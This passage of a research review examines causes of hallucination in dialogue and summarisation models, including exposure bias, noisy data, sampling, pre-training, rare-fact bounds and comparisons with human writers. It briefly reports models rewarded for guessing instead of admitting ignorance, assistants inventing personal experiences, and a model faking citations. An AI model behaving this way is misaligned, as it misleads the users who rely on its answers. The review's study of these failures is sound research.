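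About four-fifths of the hallucinations remained after minimum risk training, so exposure bias was only a partial cause even where it did most harm. Minimum risk training also rewards similarity to the human translation, which may account for some of the improvement. Exposure bias mattered least when the test data resembled the training data, as it mostly does for dialogue models, apart from some new topics. T5 is trained word by word, as GPT-2 is, yet by human ratings it may hallucinate less than people do on Wizard of Wikipedia.

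*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes how to measure how much a prediction depends on the source and how much on the words already written. A similar measurement in GPT-2 could show whether the snippet loses influence as a reply goes on.

Researchers still disagree about how much errors build up. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) isolates this buildup in models with fixed parameters, and finds that responses become less reliable as they continue because the models condition on their own output. The effect is stronger in larger models. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors do not accumulate uniformly, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall later in a text.

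Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that writing one word at a time is not in itself a statistical cause of error. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it, so a model that gave every word the right probability would also give the whole text the right probability. Exposure bias can only make existing errors worse.

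### Maximum likelihood on noisy data

Ordinary training maximizes the likelihood of the human replies, so the model must give some probability to all of them, including the strange ones. Dziri and colleagues suggest that this makes training unstable when the data is noisy. A model that spreads its probability too widely should produce more unsupported replies than people do, including some that no person would write.

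However, maximum likelihood also pushes a model toward the neutral case. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a short calculation to show why trained models tend to be calibrated. They apply it to the outputs that a model considers most probable, but it works for any category. Multiply the probability of every reply in category c by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. With p(c) and q(c) as fractions, and the same shares in every context, the training loss becomes

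L(s) = L(1) − p(c) log s + log[1 + (s − 1) q(c)].

At s = 1, the slope of this function is q(c) − p(c), which is the amplification of c under ancestral sampling. The slope is the same if the shares vary between contexts. If the model produces c too often, the slope is positive, so making c less probable would lower the loss. Training should therefore remove amplification as long as the model can make that adjustment.

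One obstacle is that the model must be able to detect the category. First-person pronouns are easy to detect, and Rashkin and colleagues' GPT-2 and T5 models used them only slightly more often than people did. It is much harder to detect whether a snippet supports a reply.

Adjusting also lowers the loss very little. Suppose GPT-2's learned probabilities gave full hallucination a 66.0% share, as in its actual replies on Wizard of Wikipedia, instead of the 19.7% in human replies. Correcting this with the best value of s would lower the loss by about 0.45 per reply. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, GPT-2's training loss was about 3.5 per token, or about 70 for a 20-token reply. Removing this large distortion would then lower the loss by less than 1%, so ordinary training could easily leave it in place.

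Later evidence confirms that noisy replies contribute to hallucination, but it doesn't show that maximum likelihood training makes models produce more hallucination than their training data contains. Loss truncation and corrected data both reduced T5's hallucination, but they would also have reduced it in a model that simply copied its training data. Noisy replies can't explain most of the hallucination that remained after training on clean data.

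### Sampling

Dziri and colleagues conjecture that a model given a snippet often assigns the correct reply the highest probability, but that sampling sometimes picks a worse one. In the example with the nurses, by contrast, choosing the likeliest output caused the bias. The effect of choosing the likeliest reply therefore depends on whether that reply is supported.

If the conjecture is right, lowering p should reduce hallucination. A stray word in an otherwise supported reply should also produce partial hallucinations more often than full ones, but this did not happen with GPT-2. Sampling from accurate probabilities only reproduces the human rate, so sampling could explain why a model hallucinates more than it would with greedy decoding, but sampling alone could not explain why it hallucinates more than people do.

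Tests in dialogue support the prediction about p. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) compared decoding methods for models that draw on retrieved documents. Nucleus sampling with a low p matched human replies about as well as beam search, but its replies shared fewer words with the source text. A higher p did worse on every measure. Counting shared words favors replies that copy the source, but Yang and colleagues' automatic judge also rated Llama 2 more faithful with greedy decoding than with nucleus sampling.

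Models that answer from memory show a similar trade-off. In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), more randomness made Pythia-12B repeat itself less but hallucinate more. But in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, GPT-4 and ChatGPT made about as many errors with more random settings as with less random ones.

In translation, searching harder for a probable output increased hallucination. When Wang and Sennrich had beam search keep 4 partial translations instead of 1, hallucination on unfamiliar material rose from 27% to 33%. With 50, it rose to 39%. A wider search is more likely to keep a hallucination that starts with improbable words but continues with very probable ones.

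Decoding settings can greatly change a category's share. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, had GPT-2 complete sentences about people from different groups. They used top-k sampling, which draws each word from the k most likely, and varied k from 10 to 2,000. Depending on k, the share of completions that were negative about Asian people ranged from 16.5% to 36.8%. More varied text was generally more negative.

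A 20-point range is as large as GPT-2's whole rise in total hallucination, so it is unfortunate that the linguists labeled replies at only one setting. But even at p = 0.6, which excludes most improbable words, GPT-2 hallucinated in about four out of five replies, so sampling was probably a contributing cause rather than the main one.

### Habits from pre-training

Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 was trained on web pages from sources such as Reddit, where people often give opinions and rarely stick to a supplied paragraph. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model keeps these tendencies after fine-tuning. If so, a model's mix of errors should be similar whichever dataset it is fine-tuned on, and should differ between models with different pre-training.

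Both predictions fit the results. GPT-2's profiles on the three datasets were much more alike than the human profiles, and on Wizard of Wikipedia, T5 and GPT-2 appear to differ from the human speakers in opposite directions. T5 and GPT-2 also have different architectures, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pre-training.

More recent tests show that familiar associations can override the information in a prompt. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described a scientist in terms that fit two people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In one example, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity.

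Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates from 2.50% to 37.23% on 2,925 of these questions. The models often gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately. Hu and colleagues also posed 500 everyday problems, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, even though walking is the usual advice for short distances. Error rates on these problems ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%.

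Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a theoretical model in which the odds of the wrong answer depend on how common its associations were in pre-training. In their proof, they assume that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidate answers, which already assumes much of the conclusion. Their experiments show only that language models choose the familiar answer.

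Choosing between two scientists is also quite different from deciding whether to talk about oneself. Pre-training is still a promising explanation for GPT-2, because it would account for both the similar profiles and the neglect of the snippet. Fine-tuning the same architecture after different kinds of pre-training would test this explanation properly.

### Rare facts and miscalibration

A separate line of theory explains why models make up facts even when their training data contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no general rule could predict. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be entirely new. (Alan Turing devised this estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953.)

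A calibrated model has to leave about that much probability for statements it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and far more of them are false, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. This gives the bound

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If N is the number of training examples, and each question has at least E possible wrong answers, then with 99% probability

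error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, and δ again measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. Wizard of Wikipedia has only 82,722 training replies. With that many examples, the term that depends only on N is 0.36, so at the same singleton rate the bound would be negative and would not imply any minimum error rate.

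*Innovation* (2026) finds a different limitation of the original bound, which becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The paper also derives new bounds that complement the earlier ones.

The bound implies that a badly calibrated model could hallucinate less. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this by training small models on invented biographies and varying how many appeared only once. Models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. In one test, where about 28% of the facts appeared once, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. This made the smallest version of T5 overconfident about those examples and cut its hallucination by roughly 40%, with little effect on its accuracy when prompted for specific facts.

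The same treatment made GPT-2 hallucinate more, whereas repeating examples at the start of training reduced its hallucination by 8–10%. The size and even the direction of the effect therefore depend on the model. Miao and Kearns suspect that this is because the two architectures process text differently.

### When the model has a source text

These theories mostly concern facts that a model must remember. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of a novel's publication date, which a model can learn only through repetition. In grounded dialogue, the model can instead read the fact in the snippet. Kalai and Vempala see "no clear statistical argument" that a model must hallucinate when it has a source, because a program that could check replies against the source could discard the unsupported ones. Such a program is hard to build, although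 recent judges do much better than the early classifiers.

The theory of rare facts still applies when a model adds something from memory that isn't in the snippet. It could help explain why GPT-2 gave New York "over 46,000 large metropolitan areas". It doesn't explain why GPT-2 went beyond the snippet in the first place. It also doesn't explain GPT-2's claim to be studying cinematography, because a program has no schooling, so there was no fact about it that could have been too rare in the training data.

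A more general result from Kalai and colleagues fits grounded dialogue better. They prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which its probabilities misclassify outputs as valid or invalid, provided that there are many more invalid outputs than valid ones. If "valid" means supported by the snippet, a model that can't distinguish supported replies from unsupported ones must write some unsupported ones. The proof assumes training data without errors. FaithDial nearly meets this assumption, but the three original datasets are very far from meeting it. On FaithDial, the result would explain some of the hallucination that remained after the cleaning.

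For models that answer users' questions, accuracy tests may be another cause of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that these tests reward guessing, because a guess may earn a point and an admission of ignorance never does. Their 2025 paper notes that giving a model search results doesn't remove this reward when the search fails to find the answer. The same applies when a snippet doesn't answer the user's question. GPT-2 and DoHA weren't trained for such tests, so the reward for guessing can't explain the 2022 results, but it could encourage later models to go beyond their sources.

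## News summarisation and later language models

The dialogue results so far come mostly from small models and three sets of conversations. News summarisation provides a test outside dialogue. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators check summaries that journalists and four automatic systems had written of the same articles. The systems hallucinated about as often as the journalists, but were more than twice as likely to misuse information from the article.

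### Journalists and four summarizers

The articles came from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC news stories, each paired with a summary, the single sentence its journalist wrote to introduce it. The four systems were trained on about 204,000 of these pairs. Maynez and colleagues then drew 500 articles at random from the test set and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and one by each system. Three trained annotators read every summary beside its article and marked any words the article didn't support.

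The comparison therefore uses the same articles for people and machines, whereas the human and model replies in the 2022 dialogue study came from different conversations.

Maynez and colleagues distinguished two types of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses information from the source, and an extrinsic hallucination adds information that the source doesn't contain. One article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, that his main rival is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan and that Boris Johnson is the current mayor. One system called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another called Goldsmith "Nigel", which is extrinsic because nobody in the article has that name. The journalist's summary gave the year of the election, 2016, which is true but also extrinsic.

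The distinction also applies to dialogue. DoHA misuses a name from the snippet when it claims that Rachel McAdams was better than Mark Waters, whereas a wizard who professes a love of surfing adds information that the snippet doesn't contain.

The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one word that all three annotators marked. A summary can contain both types, so the first two columns add up to more than the third.

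| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| PTGen (recurrent network that can copy words from the article) | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network guided by the article's topics) | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| TranS2S (transformer trained from scratch) | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| BertS2S (transformer that starts from the pre-trained model BERT) | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |

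Only intrinsic hallucination was more common in the systems' summaries than in the journalists'. The difference was 9.5 to 12.5 percentage points, and Maynez and colleagues found it statistically significant for all four systems. Extrinsic hallucination was 1.6 to 9.8 points less common, significantly so for PTGen and BertS2S. The totals differed from the journalists' by less than 4 points in either direction, which is within sampling error.

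GPT-2, by contrast, hallucinated more than people did on all three dialogue datasets. The summarisation results are another case in which the mix of hallucination types changed, but they don't support a general rule that models produce more unsupported content overall than their training data contains.

These results also count against the explanation that favoring probable outputs always amplifies the most common type of hallucination. All four systems used beam search, which looks for probable outputs. Extrinsic hallucination was the most common type in the journalists' summaries, appearing in nearly three-quarters of them, but it did not increase in the systems' summaries.

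The rates depend heavily on the requirement that all three annotators agree. Under that rule, about 77% of the machine summaries contained hallucinations, while 1,869 of the 2,000, or 93%, had at least one marked hallucination, presumably counting any annotator's mark. The same rule applied to the journalists' summaries, so it probably affects the comparison between machines and journalists less than it affects the rates.

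TranS2S and BertS2S have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in that BertS2S starts from a pre-trained model. The share of summaries with hallucinations was 6.2 percentage points lower for BertS2S, slightly more than sampling error would easily produce. So pre-training appears to have reduced hallucination here, although GPT-2's pre-training was different and could still have made it more likely to generate statements about itself.

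### Were the additions true?

In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated machine summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as true only if all three annotators found evidence for everything in it.

| System | Hallucinated summaries (%) | Hallucinated but true (%) | True, as a percentage of hallucinated summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
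| PTGen | 75.3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| TConvS2S | 78.5 | 5.4 | 7 |
| TranS2S | 79.3 | 4.6 | 6 |
| BertS2S | 73.1 | 7.8 | 11 |

Maynez and colleagues did not fact-check the journalists' summaries, which they describe as "presumably factual". Human additions were almost certainly true more often than machine ones, but this was not measured. If the journalists had done no better than BertS2S, about 89% of their hallucinated summaries would contain something false or impossible to verify, which is hard to believe of BBC reporters introducing their own stories.

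In the first table, extrinsic hallucination became slightly less common, but false extrinsic hallucination probably became much more common. If a tenth of the journalists' hallucinated summaries contained an error, about 8% of all their summaries would be both hallucinated and wrong, compared with about 65% of BertS2S's. A measure based only on whether the source supports a statement would miss nearly all of this change.

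A summary with one true addition and one false one failed the check, so the share of individual additions that were true may have been higher.

Maynez and colleagues consider a hallucination acceptable if it improves the summary and is true given the article and relevant background knowledge. They argue that a good sports report, for example, draws on its writer's understanding of the game. They acknowledge that researchers had not agreed on this, and Dziri and colleagues define hallucination in dialogue to include true additions. By Maynez and colleagues' standard, most of the journalists' additions would probably be acceptable, but few of the systems' would.

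### Newer models that reply from a text

Most current assistants go through instruction tuning, in which a pre-trained model learns from examples of requests and good answers. Many then go through preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

No study appears to have used the 2022 categories to label both an instruction-tuned model's replies and human replies to the same Wizard of Wikipedia messages. Researchers still use the dataset, but usually to measure something else. In *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2025), for example, 12 graduate students rated replies for relevance, informativeness and fluency, but not for whether the snippet supported them.

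Other studies measure support but define it differently. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) includes a test on FaithDial in which a judge based on Anthropic's model Claude classifies replies as faithful or hallucinated. Under the judge's instructions, a faithful reply can't add new facts but can include "pure conversational filler with no factual content", and its support can come from earlier messages as well as from the snippet. A judge could reasonably pass "I love it" as filler, although the linguists in the 2022 study would have called it a hallucination. A low hallucination rate under these instructions therefore wouldn't show that a model had stopped giving opinions.

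Newer models can still make both intrinsic and extrinsic errors. In an example from Yang and colleagues, three existing decoding methods all produced replies that confused song titles with album names and listed many songs that could not be verified from the source.

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison with people. Its annotators held 110 conversations with a system that searched Wikipedia, financial forum posts, government websites or technical documentation. At each turn, the annotator asked a question, corrected the choice of passages and edited the system's draft answer into a reference answer. The annotators edited 92% of the drafts.

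Other models then answered the same questions. Three annotators rated the reference answer and two models' answers from 1 to 4 for each of the 152 questions that the passages could at least partly answer. They saw the answers unlabelled and in random order, a precaution the 2022 dialogue study does not report.

| Answers by | Faithfulness | Appropriateness | Naturalness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
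| Human editors | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The models' answers were as natural and appropriate as the human answers but less faithful to the passages. This is good evidence that strong models in 2024 still went beyond their sources more than careful people did.

This result is not evidence of amplification, because the reference answers were not the models' training data. The editors were also told to stay faithful, so they resemble the workers who made the corrections for FaithDial more than the original wizards, who were trying to be engaging. An average score on a four-point scale doesn't show what share of answers contained unsupported content.

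### Avoiding hallucination by saying little

*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* automatically measured hallucination in six models after each of several training stages. The models first learned to translate between English and Hindi, then trained on English conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, FaithDial and DSTC9, in which the replies cited numbered passages.

The study's only Llama model, which has a billion parameters, gave the strangest results. The table shows its scores in English. The consistency score comes from a classifier that checks replies against the facts, and the citation score is an F1. The best possible score on both is 1.

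| Stage | Replies with hallucination (%) | Factual consistency | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 16.0 | 0.153 | 0.693 |
| After translation training | 81.0 | 0.227 | 0.287 |
| After training on replies with citations | 0.0 | 0.288 | 0.000 |

After training on thousands of replies with citations, the model no longer hallucinated by the automatic measure, but it never cited anything. According to the paper, it had learned to avoid specific claims and give only generic, noncommittal replies. Under the 2022 categories, this would count as amplifying generic replies. A model that answered every Wizard of Wikipedia message with "Sounds good" would score 62.0 points lower on hallucination than the linguists' human baseline and 94.7 points higher on generic replies.

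However, the only English reply in the paper doesn't fit this explanation very well. It answers a question about bringing alcohol to a restaurant with "you cannot bring your own liquor", which is specific and agrees with the reference response. Several unnecessary questions about making a reservation follow.

The automatic measure is also questionable. Hallucination fell by 81 points between the last two stages, but factual consistency rose by only 0.061. For Google's Gemma 2, consistency fell from 0.537 to 0.096 at the same stage, while measured hallucination stayed at almost zero. Such low consistency scores would be odd if almost none of the replies contained unsupported claims. The study has no human ratings and no hallucination rate for the human replies, so it can't show how any model compares with its training data.

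Citations were not reliable evidence of support either. When the researcher removed the cited passage from the input, about 90% of citations disappeared from the replies of the two smaller Flan-T5 models. None disappeared from Mistral 7B's replies, so it had learned to reproduce the format of a citation even when it had no passage to cite.

### Claims of human experience

An assistant that describes its childhood or feelings is making a modern form of the disclosures in the wizards' replies. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured 14 human-like behaviors in Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. These included claims to have a personal history, relationships, emotions or a body, and friendlier behaviors such as empathy.

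A model playing the user opened 960 conversations with each assistant. Many openings invited the assistant to talk about itself, for instance by asking what it had liked to do as a child. Each conversation had five turns, giving 4,800 messages per assistant. A program counted first-person pronouns. For every other behavior, three models labelled whether each message showed it, and the majority decided. One of the three was the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was being tested.

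Only first-person pronouns and validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions) appeared in more than half of the messages from all four assistants. In one case of invented experience, an assistant was asked how it handled uncomfortable situations. It replied, "For me, I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths", and described stepping outside when things got overwhelming.

Short tests would miss much of this because, for nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn. Once an assistant had behaved in a human-like way, it was also more likely to do so in its next message.

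When human raters checked a sample of these behaviors, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.62 on claims of personal history, 0.31 on emotions and 0.11 on empathy. Counts of invented personal history are therefore more reliable than counts of emotions or empathy.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that post-training discourages references to family or childhood while encouraging friendliness, which would explain why the four assistants behaved so similarly. This remains a conjecture because the researchers didn't test the models before post-training and had no human replies for comparison.

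Two newer studies do include people. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, studied online forums for people caring for relatives with dementia. They asked three models to answer the posts as a fellow caregiver would, then counted types of words in the replies.

| Replies by | First-person singular pronouns (% of words) |
|---|---|
| Forum members | 4.2 |
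| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 |
| MedGemma | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.2 |

All three models talked about themselves much less than people did, even though their instructions encouraged them to sound like peers. By contrast, GPT-2 and T5, fine-tuned on Wizard of Wikipedia, had used the first person slightly more often than the human wizards, although that comparison used a different measure, the number of replies that contained a first-person pronoun.

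Goel and colleagues also read 637 of the models' replies and found that some contained made-up personal experiences. Such claims can do harm even when the models use fewer pronouns, because forum members' real experience is part of what makes their advice worth having.

*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compares eight models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a matched human baseline. All eight differed significantly from people in claims of sentience, and the negative estimates suggest that the models made fewer. Most of the models did not differ significantly from people in claims of personal relationships. Together, the two studies suggest that newer assistants disclose less than people overall, though not in every respect. Neither study compares the models with their training data.

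### Which training data?

When Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, they knew which human replies it learned from last. For a current assistant, the "training data" could mean the pre-training text, the instruction examples or the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Companies rarely publish all of these. Human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia may have had little or no influence on the assistant, so they are no longer an obvious baseline.

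Preference training makes the comparison harder even when the data is public, because its purpose is to change how often a model gives certain kinds of answer. In the standard mathematical account, the ideal result of this training is

new probability of reply y ∝ f(y | x) × exp[r(x, y)/β],

where f is the model before preference training, r is a score for how good the reply is, and β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Suppose that 20% of a model's replies contain invented experiences, and that their low scores make each of them a quarter as likely relative to the others. Their share falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.80), or about 6%. The model hasn't failed to copy its earlier examples. It has learned from the preferences that it should give fewer replies of that kind.

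*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) is about gender bias, not hallucination, but it shows how researchers can still trace a model's output to its training data. The study used OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers also released its pre-training text, Dolma. It compared how often the model and the text associated 220 occupations with women.

For each occupation, they retrieved up to 100,000 documents from Dolma and looked for sentences that mentioned both the occupation and a gendered word such as "she" or "him". They then had three versions of OLMo write about each occupation, using 23 prompts and four decoding settings, and collected more than three million responses. Women's share in the responses minus that in Dolma is A(c), with "women" as the category.

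The table shows how far the gender split was from even, averaged over occupations, and whether women's share was generally higher or lower than in Dolma.

| Text | Average distance from an even split (points) | Women's share compared with Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 25 | – |
| OLMo 7B, pre-training only | 35 | lower |
| OLMo 7B after instruction tuning | 21 | higher |
| OLMo 7B after preference training as well | 25 | higher |

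The pre-trained model amplified the gender imbalance across occupations in Dolma, its pre-training text, and later training reversed it. The final model was as far from an even split as Dolma on average, but in the opposite direction, with women over-represented in most occupations. Comparing only the average distances would make it look as if the model had copied Dolma.

Thaler and colleagues also examined the later training data. Gendered words in the instruction examples were 61% male, a smaller imbalance than in Dolma. In the preference data, the average imbalance towards men was 12.8% in accepted answers and 20.4% in rejected ones. Matching any of these sources would not make a model over-represent women, but learning to prefer the accepted answers over the rejected ones could, although the study didn't test this directly.

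Two features of the method weaken the comparison. The pre-trained model completed unfinished sentences, while the later versions answered questions, so some of the reversal could come from the difference in prompts. Thaler and colleagues also counted gendered words sentence by sentence in Dolma, but discarded any response that mentioned both genders.

Discarding mixed responses can exaggerate a majority. If every response mentioned two people, each independently male 70% of the time, both would be male in 49% of responses and both female in 9%. Dropping the mixed responses would then reduce the female share from 30% to 9/58, or 16%. The real effect was probably much smaller, because a response about one nurse or plumber usually keeps to one gender, but it could still account for part of the pre-trained model's apparent amplification.

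Researchers could study disclosure the same way, by counting claims of personal experience in OLMo's pre-training text, instruction examples, and accepted and rejected answers, then in the model's replies after each stage of training. This would test whether later training suppresses talk of childhood and family, as Ibrahim and colleagues suspect. No such study appears to exist yet. Unsupported facts would be harder to trace, because most pre-training text doesn't come with a snippet to check it against.
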